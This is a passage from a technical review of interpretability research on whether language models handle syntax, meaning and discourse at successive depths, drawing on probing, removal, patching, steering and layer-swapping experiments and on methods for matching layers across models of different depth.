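Earlier studies covered little of this range. Of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, coreference is the nearest to discourse, and it came out well above the syntactic tasks. Their relation task covers only links between two nouns in one sentence, such as "flood" and "pipe" in "The flood came from a burst pipe", so it doesn't test discourse despite its name. Jawahar and colleagues' task about swapped clauses, which they classed as semantic, is arguably closer to discourse, but it peaked no deeper than their verb tense task.

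The October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper, which placed discourse in the late layers of modern models, has a similar gap. Its eight tasks included coreference and relations, which are the most likely basis for its conclusion about discourse. If the relations task was the usual one about pairs of nouns, the paper had no evidence about how clauses connect.

### Where probes find discourse information

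Koto and colleagues chose seven tasks to cover more of what discourse involves. Their probes had to:

- pick the next sentence from four candidates;
- put three to seven shuffled sentences back in order;
- choose the connective that fits between two clauses or sentences;
- decide which of two linked passages is central and which supports it;
- name the relation between those passages;
- divide a text into its basic units, which are usually clauses or sentences;
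- choose the better of two endings for a four-sentence story.

They froze the models and trained an MLP on the output of each layer. All seven models had 12 layers in total, and all but ALBERT, which is much smaller, had about 110 million parameters. On average across the tasks, the probes did best on layers 7 to 10 of BERT, the last three layers of ELECTRA, and the last layer of ALBERT, all three of which are encoders. ELECTRA and ALBERT fit the claim that discourse is processed in the highest layers. BERT, the model that made the hierarchy famous, fits it less well.

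BART joins a 6-layer encoder to a 6-layer decoder, and Koto and colleagues number the layers continuously across both. They found discourse mainly in layers 1 to 6, which are the whole encoder. This result shows a difference between the encoder and the decoder, and isn't evidence that discourse comes early. They suggested that the decoder specializes in generating text.

Results also differed by task. Choosing a story ending seemed to get easier with depth in all seven models, which supports the hierarchy. But RoBERTa and the first few layers of BART were best at dividing text into units, a task that can often be solved from punctuation. Most curves rose and fell from layer to layer, so an average over seven tasks hides a lot of variation.

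Some tasks also reveal little about depth because the models did poorly on them. Most models picked the next sentence correctly at least 80% of the time, but even the best layers recovered the order of shuffled sentences only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. If a model barely represents a property, the layer where a probe does best doesn't reliably show where the model processes it.

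Part of the difference between models may come from which token vectors were used. For BERT and ALBERT, Koto and colleagues used the vector of the special token at the start of the text. For the other models, they averaged all the token vectors in each sentence. As in Jawahar and colleagues' tests, information may take several layers to reach the special token, which could make discourse appear in later layers. BERT and ALBERT did worst in the early layers. The paper's appendix repeats the tests on both with averaging, and anyone comparing depths across the seven models should use those results too.

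The pattern was more stable within the BERT family. BERT-large's curves had much the same shape as BERT-base's, and the best layers for a given task were largely the same in the English, Chinese, German and Spanish versions. As with Tenney and colleagues' two models, a shared design and training method could explain the similarity.

Eichin and colleagues tested discourse relations in much larger models. Their data came from DISRPT, a collection of 224,281 labelled relations in 13 languages. The labels follow different theories of discourse, so the team first mapped them to a common set of 17 classes. For example, "restatement" in one theory and "equivalence" in another both became "reformulation".

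Their probes did not read the residual stream. They read attention scores, on the argument that a decoder can only connect two passages through attention. For each attention head h, the probe received the highest score within the first passage, the highest within the second, and the highest between the two:

c_h = max A_h(i, j), for tokens i in the second passage and j in the first

where A_h(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. A whole layer is thus reduced to three numbers per head. This was enough to compete with a specialised system. The probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a fine-tuned multilingual encoder, and the best probe beat that encoder by 10.3 points.

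The results by layer come only from Aya-23-35B, the 40-layer multilingual decoder that gave the best probe. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15, about a third of the way up. In the later layers it dropped by about 5% to 10% for the Germanic and Romance languages, and by almost 50% for Turkish and Thai. Accuracy for Turkish, Thai and Chinese then rose again in the final layer.

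| Model | Layers | Information | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | Average of seven discourse tasks | 7–10 | 0.58–0.83 |
| ELECTRA | 12 | Average of seven discourse tasks | 10–12 | 0.83–1.00 |
| ALBERT | 12 | Average of seven discourse tasks | 12 | 1.00 |
| Aya-23-35B | 40 | Topic changes, lists and other text organisation | 5–15 | 0.13–0.38 |
| Aya-23-35B | 40 | Contrast; one action making another possible | 10–20 | 0.25–0.50 |

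In Aya, every kind of relation in the table was readable without the upper half of the model. Topic and text organisation, which one might expect to be the most global properties, were readable earliest.

The contrast with Koto and colleagues' encoders is hard to interpret because the two teams measured different things. Attention scores show how tokens gather information, but not what they gather. If the tokens of the second passage have collected everything they need from the first by layer 15, later heads could serve other functions, and the attention scores would no longer reflect the relation even though the residual stream still held it. The drop in Aya's later layers is therefore weak evidence that discourse information disappears there. The early plateau is more informative, since it shows that attention patterns already differ between relations at that depth. But these differences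 could partly reflect the presence of a connective or the length of the passages, since the highest attention score depends on how many tokens are compared.

If discourse information does fade towards the top of a model, a test of the last layer alone will underestimate it. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 models for *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 datasets. They tested five types of phenomenon, including discourse (rhetorical structure, for example), and found that models did better on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning or discourse. These results cannot show at what depth discourse is strongest, because a low score might mean either that a model represents discourse poorly or that it does so mainly in earlier layers.

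### Which connections affect the choice of an ending

Miao and Kan asked which parts of a model affect its behaviour. They gave the 24-layer GPT-2 medium a clause, a connective and two possible endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The prompts list both endings and differ only in the connective, so the model has to use the discourse relation to choose.

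They then looked for the connections that carry this difference. A connection here is the path by which the output of one attention head or feed-forward network reaches the input of another. They ran the model on the "but" prompt, replaced the activation on one connection with its value from the "so" prompt, and measured the change:

effect of connection e = L("but" run with e taken from the "so" run) − L("but" run)

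where L is the model's score for the "so" ending minus its score for the "but" ending. A large effect means that the connection helps to turn the connective into a choice. Testing every connection this way would take a separate run for each, so they used an approximation:

effect of e ≈ (activation in the "so" run − activation in the "but" run) · gradient of L

The gradient estimates how much L would change for a small change in the activation. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection.

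They repeated this for 13 kinds of relation, using a dataset in which another language model had written the alternative endings. For most relations, about 200 connections were enough to restore about 90% of the full model's preference for the original ending. The same number of randomly chosen connections restored almost none of it. A circuit for a different task, working out that "John" should receive the drink in a sentence about John and Mary, levelled off at about 50%. So the connections they found do something more specific than predict the next word.

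To see where discourse differs from simpler processing, Miao and Kan found circuits for five other features: antonyms, synonyms, negation, modality (words such as "might" and "must") and coreference. In the lower layers, every important discourse connection also belonged to one of these circuits. Connections found only in the discourse circuits mostly started in layers 8 to 16 and ended in layers 10 to 20. Miao and Kan conclude that the lower layers handle shared linguistic features and that more abstract discourse processing emerges in higher layers.

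This is the best causal evidence for the top step of the hierarchy, and it supports a moderate version of that step. The discourse-specific connections come after the lowest layers, but they span a wide band in the middle and upper-middle of the model and mostly stop before the last few layers. The circuits also need early connections. In one comparison, a circuit that failed on some dialogue examples lacked a link from the input embedding to the first feed-forward network, which Miao and Kan associate with reading the connective. The model therefore seems to process discourse relations across much of its depth.

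Whether a connection is found only in the discourse circuits also depends on the five features chosen for comparison. None of them is sentence structure, so a connection in layer 12 that helps GPT-2 work out the subject of a clause would count as specific to discourse. The team calls the comparison preliminary. The circuits may also partly reflect the team's fine-tuning of GPT-2 on the task, after which it answered correctly about 80% of the time.

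Of the five features, coreference had the least overlap with the discourse circuits on average, though it mattered more for relations in which one clause expands on another. This weakens the case for using coreference to locate discourse as a whole because, at least in GPT-2, the connections that resolve a pronoun like "she" are not a good guide to the ones that distinguish "so" from "but".

### Distance and discourse

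Discourse usually connects words that are farther apart than those connected by syntax, and distance alone can make information appear in deeper layers, because attention has to carry it to the token that the probe reads. The buried facts in Bogdan's filler test appeared in deeper layers, as did coreference in Slobodkin and colleagues' measurements when the expressions were farther apart. The double peak that Bogdan found in the 80-layer Llama may also be related to how the model processes longer texts. The online post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers.

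A test that separates the effect of distance from that of discourse processing would keep the distance fixed and change the discourse relation. In an invented example set on a winter evening, two sentences can combine in four ways.

| | "The room got colder." | "The room got warmer." |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana opened the window." | Expected result | Contrary to expectation |
| "Ana lit the stove." | Contrary to expectation | Expected result |

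All four texts have the same number of words and no connective. The relation can't be inferred from either sentence alone, because each sentence appears in one text where the result is expected and one where it is unexpected. A researcher would build many such sets and train two linear probes on the last token of each text. One probe would predict what Ana did, which attention can copy from earlier tokens. The other would predict whether the result was expected, which requires combining the two sentences.

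Because the probe is linear, it can succeed only if the network has already combined Ana's action and the change in temperature in some way. If a vector stores the two facts in separate directions, a linear probe can only add them up, and no weighted sum separates the two "expected" cells from the two "contrary" ones. Even random weights might combine the facts a little by accident, so the same test on an untrained model would give the baseline.

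The researcher would then repeat the test with neutral filler between the sentences, such as a remark about the time. If depth reflects only distance, both probes should start to succeed at about the same layer, and both should start at a deeper layer when filler is added. If relating the sentences takes further processing, the relation should become readable some layers after the action, with a similar gap at every distance. The strong claim that discourse belongs to the highest layers requires the relation to first become readable near the top even without filler.

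Miao and Kan's experiment comes close to the first half of this test. They changed the relation while keeping the opening clause and the two endings fixed, so the distance stayed nearly constant. But they did this by changing the connective, so some of the connections they found may simply carry the identity of "so" or "but". They also did not vary the distance separately. Koto and colleagues compared texts of different lengths in their sentence-ordering task and found that accuracy fell as the number of sentences grew. They made that comparison only at each model's best layer, so it doesn't show whether the best layer changes as texts get longer.

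## Do interventions show that models compute in this order?

Miao and Kan went beyond probing by changing GPT-2's activations and measuring the effect on the ending it chose. Interventions like theirs can test causal order, but most existing ones test something weaker, such as whether the model needs a given layer.

### What each intervention can establish

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What an effect shows | How it can mislead |
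|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or swapping layers | Skips a layer, or runs two neighbouring layers in the opposite order | The output depends on that layer, or on the order of the two | It doesn't identify the information involved, and later layers may make up for the loss |
| Removing a property | Deletes the directions from which a linear probe reads the property | The model needs information that lies along those directions | The deletion may destroy other information, or leave nonlinear traces of the property |
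| Patching | Replaces an activation with one from another input | The activation is enough to carry a difference between the inputs | The mixture may be a state that no real text produces |
| Steering | Adds a chosen vector to the activations | The vector is enough to change the result | A large vector may disrupt the model in unrelated ways |

Deletion and removal test necessity, while patching and steering test sufficiency. If a model produces wrong verb forms after a researcher erases information about tense, the model needed something she erased, but not necessarily the information about tense. If adding a past-tense vector turns "thanks" into "thanked", the vector was sufficient for the change, but the model may normally rely on a different signal.

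All four methods can also push activations outside their normal range. A model learns to process the vectors its earlier layers produce, so its response to other vectors may reveal little about how it normally works. If the model fails after an intervention, it may have lost the information, or it may have received a vector it hadn't learned to process. Researchers therefore usually compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

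### Removing linguistic properties from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT-base and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read the property, deleted the directions that it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting one direction w, a vector of length 1, means computing

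h′ = h − (h · w) w

so that the new vector h′ has no component along w. The technique is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

In the first experiment, the deletion came after BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. BERT only had to reproduce words that were visible in the input, and it was right 94% of the time before any deletion. The control deleted the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

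| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity types | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
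| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but removing that information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that BERT encodes at a layer and doesn't use there.

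The effect of removal also depended on the type of word. In a version of the test that hid each word from BERT, removing coarse tags lowered accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners, but by 9 on nouns. After the removal, BERT often predicted content words in place of grammatical ones, such as "rotate" for "and". So a property with a large average effect may matter mainly for a small set of words.

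### Where removal does the most damage

Elazar and colleagues then made the deletions at each layer in turn and let the remaining layers run as usual. This is the closest existing test of causal order for several linguistic levels. Its results differ greatly between hidden and visible words.

When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing coarse part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3, with another peak at layer 12. Removing entity types did the most damage at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Parts of speech came first, as the hierarchy predicts, but entity types came before phrase structure. These gaps are only a layer or two, and removing phrase starts did little damage.

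Decoding order differed from causal order here. Probes could read a hidden word's part of speech accurately only towards the top of the model, yet removing this information did the most damage near the bottom. A recovery test also showed that the model depended on the information in its early layers. After the researchers deleted part-of-speech information at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag, so BERT evidently couldn't rebuild the information from what was left.

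When the words were visible, removing information about parts of speech or entity types did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 and 31 points, respectively. Tenney and colleagues also used visible words in their probes, but they found parts of speech at the lowest position in the layer order. Elazar and colleagues interpreted their own result as contradicting the pipeline on this point.

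However, layer 11 may be where BERT has too few layers left to repair the damage. After a deletion in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered part-of-speech information to within 6 to 13 points of normal. After deletions in higher layers, the shortfall was 17 to 46 points. If BERT uses a property throughout but can restore it after an early deletion, late deletions will do the most damage regardless of where BERT first used the property.

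### How much of the damage is collateral

INLP deletes a great deal. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions to remove dependency labels leaves very little of anything else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with two gentler methods. Mean projection needs one direction for each label,

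w_i = (mean vector of label i) − (mean vector of all other labels)

which comes to 41 directions for dependency labels. LEACE, the other method, deletes a similar number and comes with a proof that no linear information about the labels remains. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any deletion.

| Property | INLP | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
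|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In this rerun, INLP did less damage than random deletion for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT used them. With the gentler methods, removing any of the three did more damage than random deletion, but much less than the original figures suggested. Removing dependency labels lowered the score by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

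The rerun supports the conclusion that BERT uses syntactic information, but it casts doubt on the size of the effects in Elazar and colleagues' work, including the layer-by-layer comparison, which also relied on INLP. INLP tends to remove more than the target information, and if the excess differs between layers, it could change which layer shows the most harm. The result for phrase boundaries is more reliable, because removing them had no harmful effect even with this method.

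### Steering inflection

The August 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper describes how they tested steering, which was weaker in strongly compressed middle layers although probes still succeeded there. For each inflection, such as past tense, they built a steering vector

s_i = μ_i − λ · (average of the other inflections' mean vectors)

where μ_i is the mean vector of words with inflection i. They added it to the activations of 1,000 words and checked whether a nonlinear probe changed its prediction. In most models, it nearly always did. In the Qwen2.5 models, effectiveness fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 at around 10% depth and then recovered.

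The steering experiment measured the probe's predictions rather than the model's output, which the paper lists as a limitation. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores inflection at those layers.

Compression is also an incomplete explanation. GPT-2 and Pythia compress their middle layers about as strongly as Qwen2.5 1.5B does, but only the Qwen2.5 models had an unusually large drop.

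The choice of λ illustrates the problem of abnormal activations. The mean vectors of all inflections share a large component, which cancels out at λ = 1, leaving mainly what distinguishes past tense. At λ = 100, the largest value tested, the steering vector contains roughly −99 times this shared component, which has nothing to do with tense. Li and Subramani found the same pattern at all five values of λ, so excessive strength alone doesn't explain the dip in Qwen2.5.

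### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They either skipped one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without further training, and measured next-token predictions on ordinary text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-choice accuracy.

That range doesn't apply to layer 1, where deletion or swapping was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread over many unlikely tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though GPT-2's predictions largely stayed the same. Both interventions did little harm in the layers between, and swapping two layers did less than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found in a deletion test that only the first layer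 was crucial and that deleting any other made almost no difference.

Lad and colleagues describe layer 1 as an extension of the input embedding, which converts token vectors into the form the rest of the network uses. Without this layer, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training, so the damage at layer 1 doesn't show that the layer handles words or syntax.

They then combined these results with attention patterns, probes and measurements of single neurons, and proposed four stages that they expect in all decoders. The depths in the table are approximate.

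| Stage | Depth | What the layers do | Evidence | Nearest linguistic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join pieces of words and names into units | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens | Lexical |
| Feature engineering | Up to the middle | Build features from context | Probes for word sense do best around the middle | Semantic |
| Prediction ensembling | From the middle on | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that favour particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% depth | None |
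| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Rule out unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common | None |

In detokenization, for example, an attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. In a test of feature engineering, a probe was most accurate in the middle layers at telling whether "bank" meant a river bank or a bank that someone robbed. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the vectors at each layer to show which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. In the middle layers these predictions were still very uncertain, so the model seemed to hold information about meaning that it had not yet turned into a prediction.

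Lad and colleagues' four stages roughly match the linguistic levels in the lower half of the model, where both go from words to meaning in context, but syntax has no stage of its own. In the upper half, the hierarchy has layers connecting increasingly wide stretches of text, whereas in their account these layers narrow the possible next tokens down to one. None of the four stages is specific to discourse, although a model could use discourse information at any point before it selects a token.

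Models could therefore share the stages without sharing an order of linguistic levels. All decoders start from tokens and must end by predicting the next one, so their first and last layers should be somewhat similar whatever happens in between. This may also explain why word meaning was hard to read from the last layers of Tikhomirova and Wulff's decoders.

Evidence for the stages is mixed. The interventions show that the first and last layers are unusual, but they don't separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because the models tolerated deletions on both sides of that boundary. The division is based mainly on the logit lens, the probes and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and warn that several stages may occur within one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

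### Do later layers build on earlier results?

If each level depends on the one below, changing an early layer should alter what later layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level maths problems written in ordinary English. They skipped one layer, s, and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed:

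change at layer ℓ = ‖u_ℓ − ū_ℓ‖ / ‖u_ℓ‖

where u_ℓ is what layer ℓ normally adds to the stream, ū_ℓ is what it adds when the model skips layer s, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They recorded the largest change at any token in any of the problems. That makes a small value informative, because even a rare dependence would have raised it.

Skipping layers in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after them. Skipping layers in the second half changed the output about as much but affected later layers much less. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the upper layers make important but largely independent adjustments to the prediction.

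They also skipped layers only at tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on those later tokens.

In a decoder, a token can use only what earlier tokens held at lower layers, so information that first appears in the upper layers during one sentence is unavailable to most layers during the next. In these problems, any information Llama carried from one sentence to another must have been present by about the middle layer. The upper layers could still use links between sentences to choose the current word, but they contributed little to the processing of later text. Bogdan's peaks for relations and analogies, in a closely related Llama model, were both in the lower half of the layers too.

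### Difficulty and depth

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether harder problems use more layers. They summarised each problem with a depth score,

depth score = Σ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is the effect that skipping layer ℓ has on later tokens. The score rises if the deeper layers matter more. They compared maths problems at different levels of difficulty, and questions that require different numbers of linked facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't increase with either.

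Another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector that carried no specific information. If the answer changed, the model still depended on that token at that depth. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and the tokens for later steps of the calculation didn't matter any deeper than those for earlier steps. A model that solved the steps one after another across its layers should have depended on the later tokens in deeper layers.

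These results count against the idea that models add stages of processing for harder problems. They don't rule out a fixed sequence of linguistic levels, in which a model processes syntax at one depth and meaning at another for every sentence, regardless of difficulty, since that would also give a flat depth score. Mathematical difficulty is also different from linguistic difficulty. In Jawahar and colleagues' agreement task, sentences with more misleading nouns did require deeper layers, at least when measured with a probe.

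How much depth a model uses depends partly on its training and isn't fixed by the architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, and these models used more depth for later steps, especially in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce this pattern.

### Punctuation in three models

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) found in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* that models differ even in which token carries information. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

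At each layer, they set the vectors of the full stops and the question mark to zero. If accuracy collapsed, the punctuation was necessary. They also set all the other vectors to zero instead. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation was sufficient.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In its last five layers, GPT-2 could answer the question using only the information held at the full stops and question mark. A probe on the content words at those layers might still find plenty of information about Harry that the model no longer needed to get from them.

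The comparison can't show why the models differ, because they vary in size and design, and the team retrained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small, restricted updates to the other two. A zero vector is also an unnatural input. At GPT-2's fifth layer, accuracy was high when the team kept only the question mark, but low when they kept the other tokens too, except the full stops. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark's signal, and accuracy did fall as the team restored more tokens.

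They also patched in activations from other prompts. When they replaced the whole first sentence in the early layers, all three models adopted the new content. This happened much less often when the replacement came in later layers, presumably because other tokens had already received the information from it. Unlike the role of punctuation, this pattern was the same across the models, and it agrees with the evidence that Llama draws on earlier tokens mainly in the lower half of its layers.

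### Does tolerance to swaps refute a hierarchy?

Swapping two neighbouring layers changes the result only if at least one of them responds to the other. Let a(h) and b(h) be what two layers add to a vector h. In the normal order, the result is

h + a(h) + b(h + a(h))

and after the swap it is

h + b(h) + a(h + b(h))

Two neighbouring layers give the same result in either order if neither layer's contribution changes when the other has already run. Tolerance to swaps is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers depend little on each other. It refutes a strict hierarchy in which every layer requires the finished result of the one directly below.

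Swapping neighbouring layers reveals little about a hierarchy whose levels each span several layers. If a 24-layer model had four levels of six layers each, only three of its 23 pairs of neighbours would straddle a boundary between levels, and swapping one of those pairs would move each layer by only one position. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers which build directly on each other are not always close together. If layer 20 relies on layer 9, swapping layers 14 and 15 leaves that dependence intact.

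Exchanging whole blocks of layers, such as 7–12 with 13–18, would be a better test. But a layer moved far from its usual position also receives unfamiliar input, so a failure would not prove that linguistic levels were out of order. Chauhan and colleagues came closer to this test by replacing one layer's activations with another's. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were hard to replace, which seems to contradict Lad and colleagues' finding. However, the two teams used "swap" for different operations and tested different tasks.

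Averages over ordinary text can also hide dependence. A model can correctly predict many next tokens from the last few words, without working out who did what to whom. The 5% to 28% of accuracy that the models lost might include the predictions that most needed several levels of analysis. Csordás and colleagues note that in earlier studies, models were generally robust to skipping and swapping layers, except on maths.

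### The test that is missing

None of these experiments removed information about one linguistic level and then measured another. Elazar and colleagues came closest, but they checked only whether the same property returned and whether BERT could still predict words. To test directly whether a model uses syntax to compute meaning, a researcher could remove from one layer the information about which noun is the subject, run the rest of the model, and check whether later layers still encode who did the thanking. To test the reverse, the researcher could remove role information and check whether later layers still encode which noun is the subject.

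| Removing syntax damages later role information | Removing roles damages later syntactic information | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model uses syntax to work out roles |
| No | Yes | The model uses roles to work out syntax |
| Yes | Yes | Each helps with the other, or the removal took out both |
| No | No | The model works them out separately, or repairs the loss |

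The main difficulty is that grammatical subjects are usually also the ones who act, so removing syntactic information tends to remove role information immediately. Half of the sentences should be passive, such as "Maria was thanked by the nurse", to break this link. The researcher should also probe for roles at the layer where the syntax is removed. A loss there shows only that the two kinds of information overlap, while a loss that first appears some layers later suggests that the model needed the syntax to compute the roles. Random deletions of the same size would provide the baseline.

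Removing syntax at each layer in turn would show where roles stop depending on it. If the model uses syntax to work out roles, the removal should harm its handling of roles up to the layer where it has worked them out, and do little harm after that. Later layers might restore the missing syntax, so the researcher could also remove it at every layer from the chosen one upwards. The test should also require the model to answer a question such as "Who gave the thanks?", since a probe may fail to find role information that the model can still use.

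## How can layers be matched between models of different depth?

Suppose an intervention showed that a 12-layer model uses syntax to determine semantic roles around layer 6. To check whether a 48-layer model does this in the corresponding layers, a researcher needs a rule for matching layers. Papers that rely on the hierarchy usually use relative depth, as Armstrong and colleagues did, which would match layer 6 with layer 24. Other rules would pair different layers, and each rule makes a different assumption about what the extra layers do.

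### Matching rules

| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute layer number | Pairs layer 10 with layer 10 | Each step takes the same number of layers in every model, and extra layers come at the end |
| Distance from the output | Pairs the top layers, then works downwards | Extra layers come at the start |
| Relative depth | Pairs layer 10 of 40 with layer 20 of 80 | Extra layers stretch every stage equally |
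| Rank order of tasks | Compares the order in which properties peak, without pairing layers | The order matters, but the gaps between peaks don't |
| Representational similarity | Pairs layers that arrange the same texts most similarly | Layers with similar arrangements do similar work |
| Learned linear map | Pairs layers if a linear map predicts one's vectors well from the other's | Corresponding layers hold the same information, in forms that a linear map can convert |

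Suppose a probe for some property peaks at layer 6 of a 12-layer model. In a 48-layer model, it might peak at layer 6 or at layer 24.

| Rule | Peak at layer 6 of 48 | Peak at layer 24 of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute layer number | Match | No match |
| Distance from the output | No match (the partner is layer 42) | No match |
| Relative depth | No match (0.125 against 0.5) | Match (0.5 in both) |
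| Rank order of tasks | Match, if the other properties keep their places | Match, on the same condition |
| Similarity or linear map | Depends on the vectors | Depends on the vectors |

Similarity measures and linear maps match layers without using probe peaks, so they might pair layer 6 of the small model with layer 15 of the large one even if the probed property peaks elsewhere.

Relative depth also requires rounding. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, give the usual formula for finding the layer of a source model that corresponds to a layer of a target model:

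source layer = (source depth / target depth) × target layer, rounded down

Layers 24 to 27 of the 48-layer model therefore all correspond to layer 6 of the 12-layer one.

Comparing the rank order of properties between models is the most direct test of the claim that all models share a sequence of levels, and Tikhomirova and Wulff's correlations between models are a test of this kind. The test needs several properties, because two unrelated models have a 1 in 2 chance of ordering two properties the same way, but only a 1 in 120 chance of ordering five the same way.

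### Two measures of similarity

Researchers can't directly compare vectors from different models, because the vectors may differ in length and their entries have no shared meaning. Similarity measures instead compare how two layers arrange the same set of texts.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Let X hold one layer's vectors, with one row per text, and let Y hold the other layer's vectors for the same texts. After subtracting each column's mean,

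CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the features of the two layers are uncorrelated.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The most similar layer by CKA was the true counterpart 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. When they compared networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to sit between the shallower one's layers. This suggests that added depth stretches the sequence of layers, as matching by relative depth assumes, although these were not language models.

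CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. In models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, where a few directions account for nearly all the variation in the middle layers, CKA would mostly compare those few. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on how the networks functioned.

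Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores everything except which texts are closest together. For each text, a researcher finds the k other texts with the most similar vectors in each of the two layers, then calculates

overlap = average over texts of (number of neighbours in common / k)

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows mathematically that two models can pass a test based on neighbour overlap but fail one based on CKA, even if all the distances between texts have the same order in both. This can happen if one model stretches long distances more than short ones.

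Comparing models by their most similar pair of layers also favours deeper models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the highest score among the deeper models' pairs is likely to be higher by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by calculating how high the top score would be if the models had no real similarity.

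### Similar neighbours at similar depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, applied neighbour overlap to 24 models with 16 to 80 layers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the vector at the last token, and compared every layer of each model with every layer of the others, using each text's 10 nearest neighbours. About 0.5% of neighbours would overlap by chance.

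For one text, an advertisement for a series on ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared 7 of the text's 10 nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6, although layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Across the models, Wolfram and Schein found that neighbours changed with depth within a model but were similar at corresponding depths in different models. They concluded that models share a progression of arrangements, stretched or squeezed to fit the number of layers.

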